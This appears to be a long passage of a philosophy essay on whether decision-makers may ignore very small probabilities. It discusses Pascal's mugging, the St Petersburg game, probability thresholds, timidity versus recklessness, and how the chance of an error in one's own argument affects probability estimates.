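Smith can allow for this, since an agent may use a smaller ε when more is at stake. If the most anyone can lose is $10 million, ignoring a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it changes the expected value by one cent. But a threshold chosen this way only approximates the expected value rule. In the St Petersburg game, the outcomes with probabilities below any threshold, however small, together have infinite expected value, so no choice of ε makes the error small. Ignoring small probabilities in such cases therefore needs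 a justification other than tolerance of small errors.

### Monton and the single life

Bradley Monton proposed a threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argued that people who always maximize expected utility (expected value, measured by how good outcomes are for the person) will in some situations needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". He concluded that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

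The danger also arises in finite games. A St Petersburg game that stops after a million tosses, and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then, has an expected value of $1 million. A player who pays that much has one chance in 524,288 of getting the money back. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) finds it even more paradoxical to pay a huge price for the shortened game than for the full one, since the full one is never worse and sometimes better. He counts this in Monton's favour.

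If players give up years of life instead of dollars, they are soon close to death. It is hard to recommend a policy that would almost certainly ruin a person's only life on the grounds that its average result over trillions of lives would be good.

This is a good reason to refuse the game, but it doesn't support a probability threshold well. Someone who stakes everything on a one-in-1,000 chance of a vast fortune will also almost certainly end up poor, and one in 1,000 is far above any threshold Monton has in mind. But nobody ends up poor by paying one cent, once, for a 10^-20 chance of a prize. These bets are ruinous because they combine a high price with a high chance of losing it, whereas Monton's rule depends only on the probability of the prize. A limit on how much of their wealth or health people may stake on long shots would match his reason better.

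Kosonen reports that Monton suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, which is slightly more than the probability of 51 heads in a row. With this threshold, only the first fifty tosses of the St Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $50. In Pascal's mugging, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10^-16, a fifth of the threshold, so he keeps his wallet. He would have handed it over if he had put the probability at one in a quadrillion, though hardly anyone can tell those two degrees of belief apart.

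According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends Monton's view, he also suggests a discount that brings probabilities smoothly down to zero as they approach the threshold. For example, a probability p could count as p − ε. With his ε, a chance of one in a quadrillion would count as half that, and a chance of one in a trillion would be reduced by only 0.05%.

That removes the sudden drop d'Alembert complained about. But he also asked by what law the probabilities should shrink, and many smooth curves would do as well as this one. Smoothing also doesn't stop a mugger whose chance of delivering is slightly above the threshold, because even if that chance gets a tiny weight, he can make up for it by promising more.

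### Does "within reason" exclude anything?

Monton calls the threshold "subjective within reason", so he does not expect everyone to adopt his figure of one in 2 quadrillion. "Within reason" implies, however, that some thresholds are unreasonable.

Some thresholds are clearly too high. Someone with a threshold of one in five would treat the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette as zero and play for a dollar. Even one in a million is too high if Slovic and colleagues were right that one car trip in 3.5 million is fatal, because a driver who decides whether to wear a seat belt one trip at a time would treat the risk of death as zero every time.

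It is harder to say what threshold is too low. Monton thinks people are required to ignore small probabilities, but someone with a threshold of 10^-1000 could meet that requirement and still give in to practically every mugger. If that threshold is reasonable, the requirement has almost no effect. Pruss (2017), in *Natural Law decision theory*, gives a case that seems to rule out such a low threshold. He suggests that an hour on an uncomfortable chair is not worth a 10^-1000 chance of any finite length of bliss, but is worth a 45% chance of a thousand years of it. He then asks where the lines should be drawn.

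Two cases narrow the range a little. To justify wearing a seat belt on a single trip, the threshold must be no higher than about 3 × 10^-7. To justify refusing Bostrom's mugger, it must be above 10^-16. Every number in between gives the usual answer in both cases, and the largest is about three billion times the smallest. The game theorist Reinhard Selten remarked that theory gives no reason to prefer 10^-5 to 10^-10. So "within reason" excludes some values, on the basis of cases rather than a theory, but it still leaves a wide range.

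*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post about Pascal's mugging, tries to get a number out of the fact that life is finite. It counts a probability as small enough to ignore if

(number of such deals in a lifetime) × (probability) < 1

so that the person should expect the event to happen less than once. On this definition, someone who will only ever face one such deal could ignore a chance of almost any size, including a one-in-ten chance of death. The post admits that the 1 is a little arbitrary and suggests that a cautious person might use 0.001 instead. With ten deals in a lifetime, that gives one in 10,000, which happens to be Buffon's number. To reach Monton's number, a person would need 2 trillion deals, or nearly 800 in every second of an 82-year life.

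The post also raises a worry about its method. The threshold was supposed to let people ignore the stakes, but how cautious to be seems to depend on them. The worry is justified, because a limit of 0.001 may be sensible for the risk of losing an umbrella but terrible for the risk of losing a child.

Personal thresholds also let someone with a lower threshold exploit someone with a higher one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that someone who gives a possibility a probability of zero will not take any bet on it. By the same reasoning, that person will take bets against it. Suppose Anna ignores anything below one in a million and Ben ignores only what is below one in a billion. Ben offers Anna $1 if she promises to pay him $10 million if an event with a probability of one in 2 million occurs. The promise has an expected cost of $5, but Anna counts that cost as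 zero. Ben can repeat the offer with as many different events as he can find.

### Trimming the extremes

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, keeps the threshold but changes what it removes. His reason is the problem that Cibinel also raised, that every outcome of a gamble may fall below the threshold. He proposes to trim the gamble at both ends:

1. Find the smallest value T that the gamble has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding.
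2. Find the largest value t that it has at most an ε/2 chance of falling below.
3. Treat anything better than T as T and anything worse than t as t, then calculate the expected value.

Suppose a gamble pays a whole number of dollars from −1 to 9,998, all equally likely. Each outcome has a probability of one in 10,000, so with a threshold of one in 1,000 the ordinary rule ignores every outcome. Pruss's rule lowers the five best outcomes to $9,993 and raises the five worst to $4, so the gamble is still worth $4,998.50.

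In the St Petersburg game, the same threshold changes only the largest prizes, counting any above $2,048 as $2,048. The game is then worth $12, compared with $9.02 under the ordinary rule. In the mugging, any ε above 2 × 10^-16 gives the right result, because Pascal trims away the mugger's reward as an extreme and only the loss of the wallet remains.

This is a clear improvement, but it does not supply a number. Pruss calls ε "mysterious" and commits himself only to its being below one in 100. The even split between the two ends is a further choice. Someone who cares more about avoiding disasters than about winning prizes might want to trim less from the bottom than from the top. (Pruss would also trim whole policies instead of single acts, to deal with chances that come up again and again.)

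### Ignoring long shots without a cutoff

Some philosophers would rather disregard remote possibilities without setting any probability to zero. One suggestion is that these possibilities cancel out. For every unlikely god who rewards people for stepping off the kerb with the left foot, there may be another who rewards them for using the right. Another suggestion applies Cramer's answer about money to life, so that 10^20 years of bliss may be far less than 10^20 times as good as one year. People may also reasonably mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain.

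The cancelling argument works at the kerb, where nobody has evidence either way. It works less well against the mugger's specific offer, because even slight evidence that he keeps his promises stops the possibilities from cancelling. Diminishing value helps only if value has an upper limit or if Pascal's belief in the promise falls fast enough as the promise grows. If Pascal minds losses twice as much as gains, the mugger can double his offer. To refuse every finite promise, Pascal has to decide that below some probability no prize is worth a serious, nearly certain loss. This is still a threshold, but it has the advantage of applying only when there is something serious to lose.

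*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives something like a threshold as a by-product of a different theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The theory forbids choosing an option only when another dominates it. In the mugging taken by itself, Pascal may keep his wallet or hand it over, because neither option dominates the other. Keeping it gives him a better chance of being no worse off, while handing it over gives him a better chance of a vast reward.

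The theory becomes more demanding once we account for how uncertain Pascal's prospects already are. How small a probability he may ignore depends on this uncertainty and on what he would have to give up, so the paper concludes that there is no general threshold. This answers Arrow better than a number picked by taste, because the limits are derived from Pascal's situation. But the theory only permits Pascal to keep the wallet, whereas Monton thinks handing it over would be a mistake.

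### Vague thresholds and ranges

Kosonen reports an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that no exact threshold excludes all the objectionable choices and only those. If the threshold is just below one in 2 quadrillion, a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of saving 10^30 lives counts in full and beats saving all eight billion people alive today for certain. A slightly smaller chance, below the threshold, counts for nothing. But choosing the first gamble over the certain rescue seems about as objectionable as choosing the second, so the rule still permits the kind of gamble it was meant to stop.

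She thinks a vague threshold may help somewhat. It avoids the awkward claim that one exact number separates negligible probabilities from the rest. But it still leaves gambles whose probabilities are clearly above the threshold, and some of those will also look objectionable. A higher threshold would exclude more of them, but it would also mean ignoring more ordinary risks.

*In Defense of Timidity*, an essay on whether individuals should give priority to the far future, proposes a range instead of a single threshold. It borrows an argument from Martin Peterson. Adding one resident never turns a small city into a big one, yet big cities exist, so "small city" has no exact boundary, and "tiny probability" may not have one either. The essay adds that the boundary of a vague word shifts with context. For example, a six-foot man is tall in the general population but short among professional basketball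 players.

Its illustrative threshold starts at one in a trillion and can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion. The proposal requires everyone to consider probabilities above this range and ignore those below it. Within the range, the threshold can move down to include a gamble with a much higher expected value than the alternative, or move to keep two nearly identical gambles on the same side. A further rule discounts negligible payoffs, so that a good chance of almost nothing doesn't beat a small chance of something important.

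These rules deal sensibly with many borderline cases, but the range still has sharp cutoffs at its ends. A big enough prize can count if its probability is slightly above one in a quadrillion, but no prize can count below that. The mugger can also always promise enough to raise the expected value until the threshold falls to the bottom of the range, so against him the range works like a fixed threshold of one in a quadrillion.

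### Is the choice arbitrary?

The best reply to Arrow is that vague and personal boundaries are common, and people don't usually think them worthless. Parents disagree about when a child is old enough to walk to school alone, and no theory supplies the exact age. Two people with the same savings may reasonably put different shares of them into stocks. If attitudes to risk can rationally differ in this way, perhaps thresholds can too.

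A vague threshold can also be usable. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen considers whether people who ignore small probabilities may ignore the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. She cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years and answers that this is above any reasonable threshold, which she can say without knowing where the threshold is.

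The reply works against the demand for an exact number, but it is weaker against the suspicion that there should be no threshold at all. Parents who disagree about the age at which a child can walk to school alone can still say that the age stands for judgment about traffic, and a child who starts a month early is only slightly less safe. It is less clear what a probability threshold stands for. As Adler noted, the expected value rule already gives improbable outcomes less weight, so a defender of a threshold has to explain why the weight should drop to zero. Monton appeals to the risk of ruin. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues instead that the evidence is too coarse to determine very small probabilities.

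Two people whose thresholds differ slightly can also give opposite answers to the same offer, however much is at stake, whereas an investor who is slightly more cautious than a friend buys slightly fewer stocks.

### One threshold for many people

The comparison with personal attitudes leaves open whose attitude should count when one agent acts for many people. Suppose an official must decide for Buffon and Monton. The ordinary average of their thresholds is about one in 20,000. The geometric average, which averages the exponents when the thresholds are written as powers of ten, is about one in 4.5 billion. Neither average is better justified. The official could use the lowest threshold in the group, but then the most cautious member decides for everybody, and if one member refuses to ignore any probability, the official cannot ignore any either.

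As Borel saw, a group also can't simply adopt a threshold that all its members share. Monton argues that a person may refuse a long shot because it will almost certainly leave him worse off. For a government, the same reasoning can support acting on a small risk. If 330 million citizens each face an independent 10^-5 risk of death, thousands of them will almost certainly die if the government ignores it.

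Many philosophers accept *ex ante* Pareto, the principle that an act is better overall if it gives every person better prospects. Kosonen applies it to a gun fired into the air at a celebration. If everyone in the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement and ignores the risk of being hit, the shot improves everyone's prospects, so firing the gun is better overall according to the principle. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities should reject the principle. If she is right, an official cannot defend a threshold by saying that every person affected would accept it.

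The same difficulty arises with benefits. According to a *Summary* of her paper on the far future, Kosonen estimates that a $10,000 donation lowers the probability of human extinction this century by one in 50 trillion if spent on preventing pandemics, and by one in 33,000 trillion if spent on detecting asteroids. Under Monton's threshold, the pandemic donation counts but the asteroid donation is worthless. Yet seventeen asteroid donations together would be above the threshold if their effects add up.

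*In Defense of Timidity* accepts this kind of result. It holds that individuals may ignore such long shots, while rich societies may have a duty to pursue them because they can spend enough to have a real chance of success. A government could then be right to tax a citizen for asteroid detection even if he is right to give nothing to it himself. The two judgments are consistent, but they mean that the government cannot base its threshold on the citizen's.

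## Why one fixed value is hard to defend

Under Monton's threshold, one donation to asteroid detection is worthless, but seventeen together may be well worth making. The same can happen with any fixed threshold, because the probability that one act succeeds may be below it while the combined probability for many acts is above it. People who use a fixed threshold must also treat two almost equal probabilities very differently if they fall on opposite sides of it, and a patient bargainer can exploit that.

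### Forty thousand car trips

Slovic and colleagues estimated one death in 3.5 million car trips, which gives a risk of death of about 1.1%, or one in 88, over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Suppose a driver's threshold is one in a million. If he applies it to each trip, he treats the risk as zero and has no reason to fasten his seat belt. If he applies it to a lifetime of driving, the risk is 11,000 times the threshold, and he should wear the belt on every trip. Any threshold between one in 3.5 million and one in 88 leads to this conflict. Buffon's number, Condorcet's and Borel's human threshold are all in that range.

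The expected value rule leads to the same choice for one trip as for many, because the benefit of wearing a seat belt and the effort of fastening it both grow in proportion to the number of trips.

Repetition is a much weaker objection to Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion than to Buffon's, as long as only one person is at risk. Someone who faced a risk of that size every second for 82 years would have a total risk of only about one in a million. But if all eight billion people faced it every second over the same period, about 10,000 of them would die of it.

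### Which acts make up one policy?

The natural reply is that the driver should apply his threshold to a policy, such as never wearing a belt, and not to single trips. This has some appeal, since people mostly form a habit about seat belts rather than deciding for each trip. Pruss would trim the extremes of whole policies for a similar reason.

But then somebody has to decide which trips belong to one policy. Suppose the threshold is one in 500 and the driver has a separate policy for each day of the week. His lifetime risk of dying on a Monday trip is about one in 610, so he may ignore it. He may also ignore the risk for each of the other days, although all seven together carry a risk of one in 88. People don't divide up their driving by weekday, but they do have different habits for motorways and for short trips to the shops. The driver could also count driving, cycling and climbing ladders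 as a single policy about accidents.

Adding up the risk over all the trips a person has left also gives odd results. At 800 trips a year, a man who will give up driving in four years has 3,200 trips left and a total risk of about one in 1,100. This is below a threshold of one in 1,000, so he may leave his seat belt off. His granddaughter, who has fifty years of driving ahead of her, is above the threshold and must wear hers on the same trip. Someone who expected to drive for a million years could ignore only risks below about one in 800 billion per trip.

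Small risks add up across a large group just as they do over a long life. If 200 million people each make 800 trips a year, about 46,000 of them will die on those trips, so their government can't ignore a risk that each person may ignore on each trip. Almost any risk becomes too large to neglect with enough time or enough people, or with enough artificial agents running the same program.

Even a single decision can be judged as a whole or in two stages, and the same threshold can favour different options depending on which is used. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a person who ignores probabilities of up to 5% and must choose between two boxes, Risky and Safe. There is a 10% chance that both boxes are winners, in which case Risky is equally likely to hold $1 million or nothing, and Safe holds $1,000. Otherwise Risky holds $20 and Safe holds $10. Judged as a whole, Risky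 has only a 5% chance of holding the million, so the person ignores that chance and prefers Safe. But once he learns whether the boxes are winners, he will prefer Risky either way. He may therefore pay for Safe now and pay again to exchange it for Risky later, when he could have had Risky for free.

A threshold may also be mostly unnecessary if choices are judged as a series. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value in every moral decision if they considered the larger series it belongs to. This seems right for seat belts, where the average result over many trips and drivers is predictable. It is less convincing for Pascal's mugger, since even a lifetime of such offers would almost certainly yield nothing.

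### Reasons that disappear below the threshold

Barrington objects that people who ignore remote possibilities can no longer distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one, and so lose reasons they need for other choices. A driver who ignores every risk below one in a million has no safety reason to buy a car with a tenth of the usual risk of death. He also has no reason to drive more carefully with three children in the back, because he ignores the possibility of a crash whether it would kill one person or four. A tie-breaking rule helps only if the extra care has no drawback for him.

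Barrington also objects, as Arrow did, that the advice can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For a single act, people can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could kill someone before applying the threshold. For an act they repeat every month, they must also decide how many months to include, which is the driver's problem again.

### The devil's tickets

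Small risks add up when they are repeated, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a problem that arises even when only one gamble ever takes place. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent.

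| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly give them nothing and leave them to die that night.

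"Better than" is transitive if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. If it is transitive, and each ticket is better than the one before, then the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies this kind of conclusion, that even the tiniest chance of a vast enough prize is better than any guaranteed one. They call a theory timid if at some point it permits refusing a slightly lower probability of a prize, however much larger that prize is. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must violate transitivity.

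A threshold determines which trade the person refuses. Someone who uses Buffon's one in ten thousand, and otherwise maximizes expected years of life, refuses the 9,206th. With Borel's human threshold it is the 13,809th, and with Monton's the 35,215th. At Buffon's threshold, the refused trade would lower his probability of surviving the night from 1.0007 to 0.9997 in ten thousand. He would refuse this excellent trade even if the devil offered 10^80 times as many years instead of ten times. Yet the threshold doesn't stop him from accepting the 9,205 reckless trades before it, which leave him only one chance in 10,000 of surviving.

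Beckstead and Thomas point out that the numerical structure of probability is well understood and has no natural break between high and low. Zero and one are special, but one in 10,000 is no more natural a dividing line than one in 9,000. They see less room for a hidden gap here than in similar arguments, which often trade the quality of a life against its length. In those arguments, someone might suspect a gap, perhaps between a life with friendship and knowledge and a life of mild pleasures.

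### The cost of refusing and the cost of accepting

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept even apart from the devil example. Under a fixed threshold, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it. The equivalent for bad outcomes seems even worse to them. Someone with a fixed threshold would rather face 10^80 years of torture with a probability just below it than an hour's headache with a probability just above it.

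They also give an argument from a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer changes the mechanism so that, when the raffle succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case. This is surely an improvement, and the engineer repeats it, each time saving ten times as many lives in the 99 cases and one fewer in the hundredth. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rate the original raffle as no worse than this final one, even though every change seemed to be an improvement. The probability at which this happens differs between theories, but it happens at some probability for every timid theory.

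Recklessness has drawbacks too. A reckless person would give up a certain century of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life. He would also prefer a game like the St Petersburg game to any prize it can pay. Barrett shows how this preference could lose him money. Suppose he owns one such game and pays a small fee to exchange it for a separate game that pays a dollar more at every stage. Once the second game has been played, his winnings are finite, so he will pay any price to exchange them for the first game. He then has the game he started with, but has lost both payments.

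The possibility of infinite rewards makes the problem worse. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats any sure thing, then so does the same chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas write that a reckless person's main reason not to smoke might be that he could live until someone discovers how to give him infinite value, with lung cancer only a minor consideration.

They leave the choice open and think readers may reasonably doubt transitivity more as a result. They also warn that even people who favour timidity may not be able to keep to it, because on one popular approach to moral uncertainty, anyone who gives a reckless theory any credence at all must have reckless preferences.

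### Vague boundaries and limits on value

In reply to the devil's argument, Barrett says that the boundary between negligible and other probabilities is vague, just as it is vague how many grains of sand make a heap. If so, no single trade seems to cross the boundary, even though fifty thousand trades together do.

This explains well why each refusal looks wrong. But the dying person still has to stop somewhere, and most people would probably want to stop very early. After ten trades, the ticket gives a 99% chance of ten billion years. Nobody has proposed ignoring probabilities that high, so a threshold, vague or exact, can't be the reason for stopping there. More likely, people would stop because ten billion years already seem like enough.

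That reason supports a limit on value rather than on probability. This is plausible for the length of one's own life, but Barrett thinks it leads to bad choices about other people's lives. Suppose someone is nearly certain that the world contains ten billion happy people, but assigns a probability of 10^-18 to being alone in it. If ten billion happy lives are close enough to the limit, the limit implies that he should prefer adding one life in case he is alone to adding 10^60 lives in case he is not. This is worse than recklessness, because he chooses a tiny chance of a tiny benefit over a near-certainty of an enormous one.

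### Ignoring small differences

Barrett prefers to apply a vague threshold to the difference an act makes. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or pay for research that has a probability of 10^-18 of leading to 10^27 happy lives. If the donor trims the extremes, he ignores the research and saves the 1,000. But suppose there is already a 1% chance that those 10^27 lives will exist whatever he does. That outcome is now too probable to trim, so he should pay for the research, even though its chance of making a difference is still 10^-18. If he instead applies the threshold to the difference his act makes, he saves the 1,000 lives in both cases.

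Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most real choices between safe options and long shots are like the donor's second choice. A voter's candidate usually already has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance slightly. Similarly, the driver has a lifetime risk of about 1%, and each trip adds very little to it. He ignores every trip if he considers only the risk each one adds, but can't ignore any if he considers his total risk.

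Someone who ignores small differences in probability can lose money and gain nothing. In an example that Barrett takes from Cibinel, a person is certain to receive $1 million and ignores differences in probability of up to 5 percentage points. He pays a small fee to exchange this for $50 and a 95% chance of the million. He then pays a second fee for another $50 and a reduction of his chance to 90%. Someone now offers him the certain million in return for his $100 and his 90% chance. He can't ignore a difference of 10 percentage points, so he pays a third fee and ends up where he began, minus the three fees.

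Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* turns examples like these into a general argument. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities needs a precise procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Some procedures, including trimming the extremes, give verdicts as fanatical as those of the expected value rule, as happened to the donor. Others lead to preferences that run in a circle, as happened to the holder of the million. Letting the threshold vary with the context still leads to one problem or the other, which counts against Nicholas Smith's view that the threshold can differ from one decision to the next. Cibinel concludes that, without some more general framework, people must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or doubt that a theory of rational decision is possible.

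### Tarsney's proof and his way out

Tarsney proves a related result from three very weak assumptions: every possible outcome could be a little better, people should prefer a certain better outcome to a certain worse one, and their preferences should not run in a circle. These assumptions are inconsistent with always preferring some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, regardless of what is at stake.

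A version with money shows how the proof works. A drum contains 10,000 tickets, and the player will receive $1 million whichever ticket comes out. Before the draw, the organizer offers him $1 for permission to mark one ticket as void. This lowers his chance of the million by one in 10,000, so if he ignores differences that small, he agrees. The organizer then makes the same offer for each of the other tickets. After 10,000 trades, the player has $10,000 and no chance of the million.

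At one trade a second, this takes less than three hours. If the player ignored only differences of 10^-15 or less, it would take about 32 million years. Tarsney grants that a circle this long is easier to accept, but still considers it a serious drawback.

He suggests that people need not have a preference between every sure gain and every long shot. They can choose without one, then let earlier choices constrain later ones. When the player sells the right to void a ticket, he commits himself to ranking his new position at least as high as the old one. With one valid ticket left, these commitments rule out the final trade, which would leave him certainly worse off than at the start, and his preferences never form a cycle.

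This makes him consistent but hardly protects him, since he may still sell 9,999 of the 10,000 tickets. Tarsney says that such extreme behaviour might be unreasonable but is not obviously irrational. If the player had followed the expected value rule, he would have refused the first trade, which gives up $100 in expectation for one dollar.

Barrett accepts that ignoring differences can make people's choices go in circles, but answers that reckless people can lose even more, as the exchange of coin games showed. Barrett also mentions resolute choice, which means choosing the best sequence of choices at the start and then keeping to it. A resolute player would see that selling all the tickets costs him the million, and would decide beforehand how many to sell. He can do this because he knows how many tickets are in the drum, but a driver who wants to treat all the small risks of his life the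 same way doesn't know how many he will face.

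## Thresholds set by the chance that one's own reasoning is wrong

The arguments about fixed thresholds mostly take the probabilities as given. For example, the drum holds 10,000 tickets, and the devil's first exchange succeeds with a probability of 0.999. In practice, someone has to work out the probability and may make a mistake. Some writers have hoped to derive a threshold from this chance of error, so that it depends on the reasoner's reliability rather than on anyone's taste.

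### A one-in-a-billion report

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Suppose also that, even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. Then

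P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the same argument had given 10^-12, or had shown the catastrophe to be impossible, the answer would still be about one in a million. For larger probabilities the correction hardly matters: with the same doubts, a calculated 10% becomes 9.99%.

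Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is more likely to have made the report's figure too low than too high, because almost any value other than 10^-9 is higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same problem, uses an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. If the model has a serious bug, it is no evidence, and the reader should go back to what he would have believed without it. If that was even odds, and he is 99% sure the model works, the challenger's chance is about 0.5%, five million times what the model gave. The essay concludes that an argument someone trusts 99% can lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most.

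The essay makes an exception for lotteries, because a tiny probability is suspect only if a mistake in the reasoning would make the event more likely. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion. The draw might be rigged, but there is no more reason to suspect that it favours Bob than that it favours any other ticket holder. P(X|not A) is therefore also 10^-9, and so is his overall probability of winning.

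### How often arguments fail

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at published science. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 of the papers in a large medical database. One statistical estimate put the rate at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

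These rates are a rough guide at best. Many of the journal errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which seldom overturn a conclusion, and medicine may be more error-prone than physics. But the true error rate would have to be a million times lower than one in a thousand before anyone could take a calculated probability of 10^-9 at face value.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. With T, M and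 C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A reader who gives the theory a 1% chance of being flawed, the model 1% and the calculations 0.1% should put the chance that at least one is flawed at about 2%.

Ord and colleagues applied this to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, below 2 × 10^-9 a year. Its argument had around thirty steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. The safety case did turn out to be flawed, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

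The corrected estimate was less than 10^-12 a year. An activity can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, but the risk of disaster if the argument fails, P(X|not A), is hard to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the risk of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument, which is fair, but they had no way to estimate the risk either.

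A second argument helps if it can still be sound when the first one fails. The physicists who studied the collider in Geneva argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that black holes that didn't evaporate could not lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, similar black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a billion. But if they all depend on an assumption with a one-in-100,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 100,000.

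### Why error is no licence to round down

The formula usually raises a probability that is smaller than the chance of a mistake, so it doesn't justify treating that probability as zero. An official with a threshold of 10^-8 would ignore the catastrophe at the report's figure of 10^-9, but would have to consider it at the corrected figure of 10^-6. With a billion lives at stake, the expected loss at the corrected figure is 1,000 deaths.

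Allowing for the chance that one's reasoning is wrong can also make a mugger's offer harder to refuse. Suppose Pascal assumed that nobody has magic powers when he put the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10^-16. If he allows one chance in a million that this assumption is wrong, and one in 100 million that the mugger would then deliver, the probability rises to about 10^-14. The expected gain from handing over the wallet rises from 99 happy days to about 10,000.

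Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

They also applied the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's figure of 10^-9 and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10^-6, the average is about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

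### Evidence too coarse to use

Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities, defends ignoring very small probabilities on the grounds that people can't tell them apart. Her defence covers only tiny credences that come from ignorance about how the world works, such as Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise. It leaves open whether people may also ignore tiny chances that they know, such as the chance of a long run of tails from a fair coin.

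On this view, evidence supports probability estimates only to a limited precision. A weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. When the evidence can't distinguish two probabilities, people may treat them as equal. They may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and, for the same reason, 0.00001 as zero.

Rethink Priorities uses this argument to answer four objections to thresholds: that they leave out outcomes that matter, are no help in choosing between two options below the cutoff, change the rules of rational choice at some point on the scale, and have arbitrary values. A threshold's value is less arbitrary if the evidence sets it. The rules needn't change at the threshold, because the expected value rule may hold for every probability, however small, even though people can't follow it below that point. Someone who has evidence that one of two unlikely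 plans is better can stop rounding their probabilities down to zero for that decision.

The case for ignoring remote possibilities even when the outcomes are important depends on there being many such possibilities at once. Suppose an anti-asteroid missile has roughly one chance in a billion of saving humanity. Suppose also that there is one chance in 5 billion that a terrorist will steal it to steer the asteroid towards Earth, and one in 2 billion that the future holds so much suffering that an impact would be a mercy. Whether to build the missile then depends on tiny differences between guesses, so it seems reasonable to ignore all three possibilities.

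Rounding down seems much less reasonable when only one possibility matters. Clatterbuck finds the case for it weakest when the missile's chance of success lies between zero and one in 900 million and nothing is likely to go wrong. The suggested answer is to act on a figure from the upper part of the range, since wasting a missile is far better than losing the Earth. This is sensible, but it makes rounding down depend on the stakes. A mugger can use the same reasoning, because keeping a wallet is worth little compared with 10^18 happy days.

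Coarse evidence also gives no special reason to treat a probability as zero. A kitchen scale that measures to the nearest gram reads zero for a grain of rice, but a cook who wants the weight of a million grains shouldn't multiply by zero. When the evidence is very poor, the rule can lead people to ignore large risks. If a forecaster can say only that a disaster's probability is between 0% and 2%, the rule allows him to treat it as zero, although a 1% risk of disaster is well worth preventing.

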